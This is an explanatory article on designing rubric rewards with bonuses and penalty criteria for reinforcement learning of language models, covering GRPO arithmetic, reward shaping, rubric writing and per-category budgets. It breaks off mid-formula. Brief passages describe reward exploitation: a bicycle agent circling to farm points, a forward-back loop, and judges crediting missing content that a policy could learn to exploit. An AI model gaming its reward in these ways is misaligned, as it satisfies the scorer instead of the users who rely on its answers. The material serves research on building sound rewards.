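# Rewarding Good Features and Penalising Faults in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

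## How a reward trains a language model, and what bonuses and penalties add

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Language models usually go through this after first learning to predict text. In mathematics and programming, the reward can simply be 1 if the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. An answer to a health question is harder to score because it should have several features and avoid several faults. Researchers have therefore built rewards that add points for the wanted features and subtract points for the faults. How to design such a reward, and whether it trains a better model than the simple score does, are open questions. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes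 from small open models whose outputs were scored by another language model.

### One question, four answers

Take the question "Which drug reverses an opioid overdose?" The correct answer is naloxone. The language model in training is the policy, and because it picks each word partly at random, it can answer the same question in different ways. Each sampled answer is a rollout. Suppose the policy produces four:

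- Answer A names naloxone, explains correctly that it displaces opioids from their receptors, and tells the reader to call an ambulance.
- Answer B names flumazenil, which reverses a different class of sedatives.
- Answer C names adrenaline.
- Answer D names naloxone, but adds that after one dose the person is out of danger and can stay alone. This is false and dangerous, since naloxone can wear off before the opioid does.

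A judge, which may be a simple program or another language model, now checks the answers. An accuracy reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

The training algorithm has to turn these numbers into changes to the policy. A common choice is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeekMath work and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied it at larger scale to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt by computing an advantage:

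advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that, in this whole family of methods, a positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. Every token in answer D therefore gets +1, so the sentence about leaving the person alone becomes more likely along with the word "naloxone".

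If all four answers had been correct, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 1 and 1. Each reward would equal the mean, the top of the fraction would be zero for every answer, and the policy would not change. The same happens when all four are wrong. (The standard deviation is zero as well, so implementations add a small constant to the bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing by zero.)

These groups, in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, are common. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers will be like this with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With four answers, that is 12.5% when the policy is right half the time and about 66% when it is right nine times in ten. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured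 solve rates, and found that 44% of groups would be all correct or all wrong at the usual group size of eight.

Bay and Yearick also proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation sets the size of the whole update for a prompt. With k correct answers out of G, it equals √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.5 for an even split of eight answers and 0.33 when only one of the eight is correct. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the update sizes would be the squares of these values, 0.25 and 0.11. The division therefore gives uneven groups more weight, though still less than an even split. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect as a bias towards questions that the model answers nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division.

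### What a correct final answer leaves open

An accuracy reward gives answers A and D the same score, though only one of them is safe to follow. *FaithMed* (2026), a project on training models for evidence-based medicine, starts from the observation that an outcome reward shows whether the final answer is correct but gives little guidance on whether the steps before it were faithful to the evidence.

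Luck makes the problem worse where the possible answers are few. A policy that guesses blindly among four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and the update then reinforces whatever faulty reasoning came before the guess. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models this case and finds that adding more wrong options lowers the chance of an accidental success. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, of which accuracy rewards are the standard example.)

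There is some evidence that training on accuracy alone produces more correct answers that the model's reasoning does not support. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested models that reason about images and text. Accuracy-only training raised the share of correct final answers, but the share that had both a correct final answer and consistent reasoning stayed at about 47% on average over five benchmarks.

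*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. Gains in accuracy showed no significant correlation with gains in the causal importance of the reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.17). On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and hard to verify, separate models trained to answer directly, without reasoning, improved about as much. On tasks where the reasoning scored well on these measures, training with it produced a clearly larger gain than training without it. An accuracy reward can therefore lead to useful reasoning, but a correct answer receives the same reward whether or not the reasoning contributed to it.

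### Adding one bonus and one penalty

A reward can score more than the final answer. A criterion is a single statement about an answer that the judge marks as true or false. A bonus criterion adds reward when a desired feature is present, and a pitfall criterion subtracts reward when a named fault is present. A rubric is the list of criteria for a prompt, with their weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the basic way to turn a rubric into a reward, which is to multiply each criterion's score by its weight and add the results.

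Suppose that, for the overdose question, the bonus criterion adds 0.5 to the accuracy reward if the answer tells the reader to call emergency services, and the pitfall criterion subtracts 0.5 if the answer says that the person can safely stay alone after one dose. The mean total reward is still 0.5, but the standard deviation rises to 0.61.

| Answer | Accuracy | Bonus | Pitfall | Total | Old advantage | New advantage |
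|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: naloxone, call an ambulance | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | +1 | +1.63 |
| B: flumazenil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |
| C: adrenaline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |
| D: naloxone, can stay alone | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 |

GRPO now reinforces answer A more strongly than before. Answer D's total equals the group mean, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages it, even though its final answer is correct. If the pitfall were set at −1, answer D's total would fall to 0 and its advantage to −0.58, the same as for the two wrong answers. With a penalty heavier than −1, the policy would learn to prefer naming the wrong drug to naming the right one and adding bad advice. Someone has to decide whether that order is right, and designers often limit the decision in advance with a category budget, which caps the total that all criteria of one kind can add or subtract.

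GRPO compares answers within a group, so the effect of a criterion depends on how many of the answers meet it. If all four answers had told the reader to call an ambulance, the bonus would have raised each total and the mean by 0.5, which would have changed nothing. A criterion affects training on a prompt only while some of the policy's answers meet it and others do not.

Criteria can also produce an update from a group whose answers all receive the same accuracy reward, which would otherwise produce none. Suppose all four answers name naloxone, but one earns the bonus and another incurs the pitfall penalty. The totals are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

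Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small bonus as much effect as a large one. Suppose again that all four answers are correct, that one of them earns a bonus of 0.01 and that no other criterion applies. The totals are 1.01, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives advantages of +1.73 for the answer with the bonus and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as a bonus of 0.5 would give. A small bonus for tidy formatting, even if intended only as a tie-breaker, can therefore determine the whole update on questions that the policy already answers correctly, where answers usually tie.

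### Reward shaping and the potential-based theorem

Adding points to a reward is an older idea than language models. In work on robots and games, reward shaping means adding an auxiliary reward F to the task reward R during training, while still judging the trained agent by R alone. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews this work in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The purpose is usually to speed up learning. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent may almost never reach it, and points along the way can help.

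Bonuses can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it gained points while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding back.

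Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. The agent now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back again. If it repeats this for long enough, it will collect more than the 100 points at the goal.

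Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are free of this danger. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from state to state by taking actions and receives a reward for each move. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Now give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close that state is to the goal. For each move from a state s to a next state s′, add

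F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, the policies that are optimal for R + F are then exactly those that are optimal for R, because the intermediate potentials cancel along any path. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which the discount multiplies by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the +γΦ(s₁) from the first move. After T moves, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The γ^T Φ(s_T) term shrinks to zero on an endless path if the potentials are bounded, and on a finite path the designer can make it zero by setting the final state's potential to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount.

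If the potential in Klassen's example rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3, which is the penalty that Randløv and Alstrøm had left out. The round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did without a bonus.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The guarantee comes with a limitation, because a term of this form can change how fast an agent learns but never what it ought to learn. Bahrpeyma notes that for a simple learner that keeps a table of values, adding F has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of zero.

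Bonus and pitfall points for language models generally lack the potential-based form. According to Lambert, many implementations treat a whole answer as a single action. The starting state is then the prompt, the episode ends with the answer, and the final potential is zero. A potential-based term therefore equals −Φ(prompt), which is the same for all four answers about naloxone, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. If each token is treated as a separate action, the terms cancel along the answer and leave the same constant. A criterion that scores two answers to one prompt differently therefore cannot have the potential-based form. It changes the gap between the two answers and can change which answer is best. For example, answers A and D tied under the accuracy reward, and the bonus alone would put A ahead.

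Designers usually intend this. The theorem's guarantee covers only the original reward R, and a designer who adds a pitfall for dangerous advice has already concluded that R, the accuracy reward, is not the whole goal. But without that guarantee, the policy also learns to pursue a badly chosen bonus, as it did when the bicycle earned points for riding towards the goal.

### From grading rubrics to training rewards

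Written rules were used to train language models before positive and negative points were. Shan and Shao trace this approach to Constitutional AI in 2022, which used a list of plain-language principles to guide a model's feedback on answers, and to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned combinations of written rules directly into rewards for safe behaviour.

Signed points became familiar through HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 as a test, not a training method. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, adds up their points, and divides the total by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric, so an answer that meets every positive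 criterion and no negative one scores 1.

One of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples concerns a patient with haemophilia whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of the clotting factor. It deducts 10 points if the answer never directs the user to emergency help. The answer being scored mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the user to call anyone. It gained 7 points and lost 10, and dividing the total of −3 by the 25 points available gives −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues then raise any negative score to zero. The rubric puts most of its weight on telling the user to call for help. An answer that does so at once scores 20 points more than one that never does, while an answer that does so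 only in the last paragraph gets neither the bonus nor the penalty.

Some researchers prefer to reverse the negative criteria and give credit when the fault is absent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with HealthBench. The reversal adds the penalty points to the denominator and makes scores look higher. The haemophilia answer would get 7 out of 35, or 0.2, instead of −0.12. For GRPO the two versions are equivalent as long as negative scores are not clipped. Reversing the criteria adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt and divides by a different total, and the advantage formula cancels both changes.

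All of this depends on a judge that applies the criteria correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared verdicts from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 60,896 physicians' labels for HealthBench answers. The model scored 0.62 for agreement, where 1 would be perfect. The average physician scored 0.65 when compared with other physicians, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. So the better judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Many verdicts are still in dispute, and a policy in training learns from those too.

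Researchers soon began using rubrics for training as well as grading. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them as the reward in GRPO, and other groups followed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (October 2026), in *OPD Before RL*, used HealthBench's signed formula almost unchanged. They trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,500 HealthBench conversations, used a larger language model as the judge, and let scores fall below zero. Their two other datasets, both on scientific questions, contain only positive criteria, so only one of their three tests includes penalties. Under their formula, the reward can never exceed 1, but its lowest value depends on how many pitfall points the rubric contains. The lowest value is −0.4 for the haemophilia rubric and could be well below −1 for a rubric with more pitfalls.

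## Writing the criteria: what to reward and what to penalise

An expert or a language model writes the criteria that the judge will apply, usually starting from a reference answer or notes. The writer then lists what a good answer must contain and what faults answers are likely to have, words each item so that a judge can decide whether it applies, and removes items that score the same property twice. There is fairly good evidence that reference answers help and that careless wording does harm. The evidence on listing faults is weaker, because hardly anyone has trained the same policy with and without penalties.

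### From a reference answer to a draft rubric

Gunjal and colleagues measured the effect of giving the rubric writer a reference answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write rubrics for HealthBench conversations with and without reference answers. On 1,000 held-out conversations, a policy trained on the rubrics written with references scored 35.9%, and one trained on the rubrics written without them scored 32.4%. Of the six models that wrote rubrics without references, GPT-4o led to the highest score, 34.2%, still below the score with references.

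Experts can add an understanding of what the user wants. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how rubric writers work at the data company Surge AI. Before writing any criteria, they read several models' answers to the prompt and restate the user's purpose in plain words. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. Criteria based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, and training would teach the policy to produce them.

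Reading real answers also helps when listing faults, because it shows which mistakes models make. A penalty for a fault that never appears in the policy's answers has no effect on training.

For the overdose question, a first draft and its revision might look like this:

| First draft | Problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus: names the right drug | The judge has to recall the answer | Bonus: names naloxone |
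| Bonus: explains the drug well | "Well" has no fixed meaning | Bonus: says that naloxone displaces opioids from their receptors |
| Two bonuses: says to call an ambulance; recommends emergency help | Both reward the same advice | Bonus: tells the reader to call emergency services |
| Pitfall: gives unsafe advice | Too broad to judge consistently | Pitfall: says that the person can safely stay alone after one dose |
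| Pitfall: does not mention emergency services | Repeats a bonus in reverse | None (the bonus covers it) |

### Wording that a judge can decide

Mehta and colleagues recommend putting the correct answer into the criterion, as in the first row, so that the judge checks a fact instead of recalling it. They also recommend splitting broad criteria, but only down to the smallest unit that still means something. If a rubric gave separate credit for naming a drug, stating a dose and describing how to inject it, an answer about the wrong drug, flumazenil, could earn almost as much as one about naloxone.

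A criterion's author tests it before using it. The author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees. If the judge disagrees and the wording is ambiguous, the author rewrites the criterion. The author then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, the criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The author and the judge agreed after the author defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed opening consonants.

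Without such checks, a judge may give credit for content that is missing. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 training answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion, and used GPT-5.5 to delete all the content that the criterion required. Two smaller judges then scored the edited answers. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had credited before the edit, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When the edit removed only generic statements, which should not have mattered, they kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and the rubric gives credit for asking where the patient lives. The judge gave credit to an answer that mentioned that guidelines differ between regions but did not ask where the patient lives.

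Fan and Yoon respond by having the judge score each criterion on whether the answer fulfils it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and then counting only the lowest of the three scores. When they removed these checks, along with a related cap on unsupported answers, the score of a 4-billion-parameter policy on the hardest HealthBench questions fell by 1.22 points. The deletion test covered only criteria that require content. To test a pitfall in the same way, one would insert the fault into a clean answer and check whether the judge deducts points.

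### Removing overlaps

If three criteria describe the same property, an answer with that property gets credit for it three times. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about longer opening hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but the other scores higher because three overlapping criteria reward it for making a recommendation.

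The simplest remedy is to merge the three criteria; another is to keep them and lower their weights. Yang and colleagues have a language model judge which of each pair of criteria matters more for the prompt, and compute weights from the results. On RubricBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, scoring with equal weights identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the new weights. An existing method that lowers the weights of criteria with correlated verdicts reached 78.0%.

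The weights also affected training. Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a fixed opponent, after correcting for length. The win rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights, 20.4% with the correlation method and 23.5% with the pairwise weights. The correlation method comes closest to isolating the effect of overlap, since the pairwise comparisons also raise the weight of important criteria. No weight in these experiments was negative, so the results do not cover overlap between a bonus and a penalty.

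### Rubrics as Rewards and its pitfall ablation

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues automated most of this procedure. They gave a language model each question with its reference answer and told it to write 7 to 20 criteria in four categories. Their dataset has 20,166 medical questions and 20,625 scientific ones.

| Category | What it covers | Points in the written rubric | Weight in training | Share of medical criteria |
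|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks | 5 | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes or omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 | 13.1% |

The medical rubrics contain 20,215 pitfalls, about one per question, and even the most heavily weighted pitfall is worth less than half the points of an essential criterion.

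The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training ran for 300 steps, and GPT-4o-mini judged 16 answers to each prompt. In one version, the judge decided each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights in the fourth column. In the other, which did better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The main baseline used the same kind of mark without a rubric. Compared with that baseline, rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. The gap was smaller when the baseline's judge could see a reference answer. In a comparison on the 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, the baseline with reference answers scored 31.7% and the rubric policy 35.9%. The experiments show that a rubric improves on a judge's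 overall impression, but they did not test whether it improves on checking the final answer, because none of the baselines used an accuracy reward.

To find out which parts of the rubric mattered, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on the same 1,000. Training with the full rubric gave a score of 37.2%. Removing all the pitfall criteria did not change the score. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%.

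Their explanation is that useful pitfalls are hard to generate, because the writer has to anticipate the policy's mistakes, which often takes human intuition and expertise. A language model may write pitfalls that are too vague or irrelevant to catch anything. Another of their comparisons gives little support to this explanation. HealthBench's own rubrics contain penalties written by physicians, yet the policy trained on them scored 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% for synthetic rubrics. But the two sets of rubrics differ in every criterion, so better pitfalls could have raised the score while other differences lowered it.

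A single ablation can show only that these pitfalls, at these weights, did not change this score for one small model. Differences of a point or two may be chance. The policies that scored 37.2% and 35.9% both learned from rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers. If their other settings were also the same, the 1.3-point gap between them is due to chance. The run without category labels beat the full rubric by 1.6 points, which is weak evidence that labels do harm. The 2.3-point loss from using only essential criteria is not much larger than the gap between those two policies.

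The total score can also stay the same when behaviour changes. HealthBench adds up many criteria, so a policy could make fewer dangerous statements but score no higher because it also leaves out useful details. Counting how often each policy committed the listed faults would have revealed such a change, but the ablation compares only overall scores.

### Two ways to word a fault

A pitfall criterion can describe the fault ("says that the person can safely stay alone after one dose") with a negative weight, or its absence ("avoids saying that the person can safely stay alone") with a positive weight. The two can be equivalent, as with the reversed HealthBench criteria, but only if the sign of the weight matches the wording.

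*Rubrics as Rewards* words some pitfalls so that they are true of a good answer and others so that they are true of a bad one. A footnote describes the pitfalls as positively worded, which would explain why their training weight is +0.9. But the instructions for the generator require each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to carry −1 or −2. In a published rubric about the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient whose blood is too acidic, the pitfall is true if the answer leaves out the risks of correcting the acidity too quickly. In another, about the solubility of boric acid, the pitfall is true if the answer avoids a mistaken assumption. Both carry −1. Applied literally, a weight of −1 would penalise the chemistry answer for avoiding the mistake, while +0.9 would reward the medical answer for leaving out the risks. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives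 one overall mark may work out what the writer meant, but a formula that adds up separate verdicts applies the weights literally.

The bicarbonate pitfall also nearly duplicates a criterion in the same rubric, which gives 4 points for explaining that a partial correction avoids the complications of rapid overcorrection. Its main effect is to increase the difference between including and omitting that explanation from 4 points to 5. If many pitfalls in the ablation penalised omissions that the rubric already covered, removing them would have changed the reward very little. That could explain the identical scores just as well as poor pitfalls could. A pitfall adds more when it penalises something an answer might wrongly say, because bonuses for required content don't cover that.

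Later projects keep track more carefully of whether each criterion describes wanted or unwanted behaviour. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tell the judge that some criteria describe undesirable behaviour and that a good answer should fail them. For example, the judge should mark "Is overly verbose" false for a concise answer. Fan and Yoon have the rubric writer label each criterion as describing wanted or unwanted behaviour, then convert the verdicts so that a higher score is always better. Mehta and colleagues' formula treats each penalty criterion as a requirement, and deducts points if the answer violates it but adds nothing if the answer meets it. None of the three projects measured how often a judge mistakes unwanted behaviour for wanted behaviour, or the reverse, without such help, so the harm from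 mixed wording is plausible but unmeasured.

### Better pitfalls from documents and experts

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) generates the pitfalls together with the question. A language model reads a document and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric in a single pass. The rubric can therefore draw on details in the document that the reference answer leaves out. *ARES* rejects any rubric without negative criteria. The resulting 101,847 questions have 1,108,163 criteria, of which 291,116 are negative, or nearly three per question, compared with about one in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The penalties are also heavier. In a question about cold sores, an answer earns 10 points for identifying the virus and loses 10, again for an omission, if it leaves out the distinction between two amino acids.

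Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these rubrics and compared it with one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. This is one of the few direct comparisons with something like an accuracy reward. The average score over seven benchmarks was 52.7 with rubrics and 48.3 with right-or-wrong rewards. Most of the difference came from IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the rubric-trained model scored 54.9 and the other 35.6. HealthBench rose from 36.1 to 41.5 and grade-school mathematics from 84.9 to 87.0, while a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge barely changed. The right-or-wrong run used short-answer questions, so the two runs differed in more than the reward.

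In the same paper, Li and colleagues kept their questions but replaced the rubrics with three simpler rewards, all of which led to higher scores on HealthBench. The question-specific rubrics, with nearly three penalties each, led to a score of 41.5. A judge with no rubric led to 44.4, a fixed list of general qualities such as accuracy and clarity led to 46.0, and a judge that compared each answer with the reference answer led to 50.1. The specific rubrics had the best average over all seven benchmarks, but their lead over the general list was only 0.9 points, within the margin of error. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the same rubrics without the negative criteria, so it is unclear whether the penalties helped, did harm or made no difference.

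If synthetic pitfalls miss the mistakes that matter, an alternative is to use expert authors. In Mehta and colleagues' project, one expert writes the prompt and a reference response, and the rubric follows from that response. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Each of their 1,000 training prompts has 10 to 40 criteria. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of these prompts raised the share of criteria it met on held-out prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%, and raised its scores on two outside tests of instruction following by 8.4 and 10.1 points.

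These gains don't show whether penalties help. Mehta and colleagues' formula has separate multipliers for bonuses and penalties, but they set both to zero for this run. Every criterion was a requirement, and the reward was the share of requirements the answer met. The result also comes from one training run, and they did not train a second policy on synthetic rubrics for the same prompts. It shows that carefully written requirements can train a small model well, but whether experts write better pitfalls remains untested.

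### Changing the penalties during training

A rubric written before training is based on the mistakes that models make at the start, but the policy changes. Fan and Yoon adjust both the weights and the wording as it does. They sort criteria into four classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication, the last being a term from medicine for something that must not be done. The starting weights are 4, 5, 6 and 8, so contraindications count most. Within each class, Fan and Yoon group criteria further by how they change when one fact in the prompt changes, for example the patient's age. Each group then has the weight

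w = ω × exp(τ)

where ω is the starting weight of the class and τ starts at zero. At the end of each training stage, τ changes by 0.1 × (the group's error rate − the average error rate). Suppose the policy fails 40% of the contraindications in a group and 25% of criteria on average. Then τ rises by 0.015 and the weight from 8 to about 8.12. A limit on τ keeps the weight between about 6.7 and 9.6, and a further rule keeps the classes in order, so a nice-to-have that the policy often misses can never outweigh a must-have.

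The wording of the criteria changes more slowly. At the end of each stage, a language model may propose a clearer version of one criterion. The system accepts the new version only if it makes the judge agree more with a panel of reference judges on 20 held-out cases and passes a separate check that the meaning has not changed. In an example about a medical abstract, a general penalty for overstatement became a penalty for particular claims that the abstract did not support.

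Fan and Yoon compared this system with GRPO and an unchanging judge. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test with yes, no or maybe answers about medical research, rose by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three small models. Other training algorithms produced much of this gain without changing the rubric. For the model that gained 20.4 points, the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO produced a gain of 19.2 on its own. When Fan and Yoon froze the rubric's wording and weights but kept the rest of the system, the score on the hardest HealthBench questions fell by 3.17 points, which is better evidence that revising the rubric helps. However, the experiment froze bonuses and penalties together, and each configuration had only one training run.

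Once a policy has learned to avoid a fault, penalising that fault no longer distinguishes between its answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore broaden the penalty. For each prompt, their system samples four answers in the normal way and four more with the rubric included in the prompt. If all eight avoid the fault, a language model rewrites the pitfall to cover subtler versions of it. Every answer that triggered the old pitfall should still trigger the new one, as should some that narrowly avoided the old one. In the overdose rubric, "says that the person can safely stay alone after one dose" might become "says or implies that the person needs no monitoring after one dose". If all eight answers commit the fault, the system narrows the pitfall to clear violations, so that less serious ones are not penalised. Similarly, bonus criteria become stricter when every answer meets them and easier when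 none does. The rewritten criteria apply only to the current answers, and the system returns to the original rubric the next time it uses the prompt.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the rewriting raised the share of prompts whose answers received different rewards from 74.8% to 85.3%, so more prompts contributed to training. The full method also trains the model to reproduce improvements that it first makes when it can see the rubric. It beat fixed rubrics by 2.4 to 3.1 points for three models, averaged over seven benchmarks. Part of that lead came from sampling more answers. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.9 with fixed rubrics and 46.9 with the full method, but fixed rubrics reached 45.5 when they also used eight answers per prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not test the widened penalties and the stricter bonuses separately.

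They also reran an earlier method, OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria after comparing the policy's answers with one another. It averaged 0.1, 1.4 and 1.3 points more than fixed rubrics for the three models, again with twice as many sampled answers. Another earlier system, DR Tulu, also updates its criteria from the policy's answers.

These methods base their changes mainly on the latest answers, so an edit can undo an earlier one. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a record of past failures and edits, which a language model consults before it adds, deletes, merges, splits or reweights criteria. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 41.6% on GPQA-Diamond and 36.0% on HealthBench, compared with 37.6% and 31.2% for the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. These comparisons, too, changed the whole rubric at once, so they don't show how much the penalties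 contributed.

Revision can also make a criterion worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, no answer met a criterion that required asking where the user was, so the system relaxed it to require only an acknowledgement that practice differs between regions. The new criterion gives the policy an easier first step, but in Fan and Yoon's stent example, an answer received undeserved credit for almost exactly this remark while leaving the patient's question about check-ups unanswered. Zhang and colleagues had a language model audit samples of the rewrites, and it judged that 94% to 98% preserved the original intention. Fan and Yoon's stricter procedure would probably have rejected this rewrite, because it no longer requires asking where the user is.

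## Setting a budget for each category so that the total reward is bounded

Rubrics differ in length between prompts, and some systems that revise a rubric during training also add criteria to it. If each pitfall has a fixed penalty, the maximum total penalty grows with the number of pitfalls. A category budget sets the maximum for the category first, then divides it among the criteria.

### Dividing the budget

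Suppose a category has a budget B and contains N criteria. Each criterion that an answer triggers adds or subtracts B/N, so an answer that triggers k of them gains or loses k × B/N. Since k cannot exceed N, the category can change the total reward by at most B. Adding criteria to the category reduces the weight of each one but does not change this limit.

Let the accuracy reward be worth a. With a bonus budget B₊ shared by N₊ bonuses, and a pitfall budget B₋ shared by N₋ pitfalls, the total reward is

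R = a × c + B₊ × (k₊/N₊) − B₋ × (k₋/N₋)

where c is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The lowest possible total is −B₋, for a wrong answer with every pitfall and no bonus. The highest is a + B₊, for a correct answer with every bonus and no pitfall.

Suppose the accuracy reward is 1, three bonuses share a budget of 0.3, and four pitfalls share a budget of 0.4. Each bonus then adds 0.1, each pitfall subtracts 0.1, and the total reward ranges from −0.4 to 1.3. If the designer adds three more bonuses, each of the six is worth 0.05 and the range stays the same.

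Categories can have different shares of the total. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, gives each category a fixed percentage of the score and scales the weights of the criteria inside it to add up to that percentage. If a criterion does not apply to a task, its weight is redistributed among the remaining criteria in the category. For example, one category is worth 7% of the score whether or not its two conditional criteria apply. The benchmark uses this rule for scoring, but the same arithmetic works for a training reward.

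A budget does not stop overlapping items in a category from counting the same fault twice. If someone adds a second description of an existing fault to the four pitfalls, the penalty for each item falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The duplicated fault then carries a total penalty of 0.16, and the other three faults are penalised less than before.

In GRPO, budgets mainly control how much of the difference between two answers' rewards comes from accuracy and how much from bonuses and pitfalls. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying the whole reward by ten doesn't change the advantages. However large the rewards are, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G answers, which is about 2.65 for a group of eight. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits this division, so bounding the reward also limits the size of the advantages. In the example, rewards range from −0.4 to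 1.3, so no advantage could exceed 1.7.

### Keeping correct answers ahead of wrong ones

In the example, a correct answer that triggers every pitfall and earns no bonus gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A wrong answer that earns every bonus and avoids every pitfall gets 0.3. The worst correct answer therefore still beats the best wrong one. In general this requires a − B₋ > B₊, or

B₊ + B₋ < a

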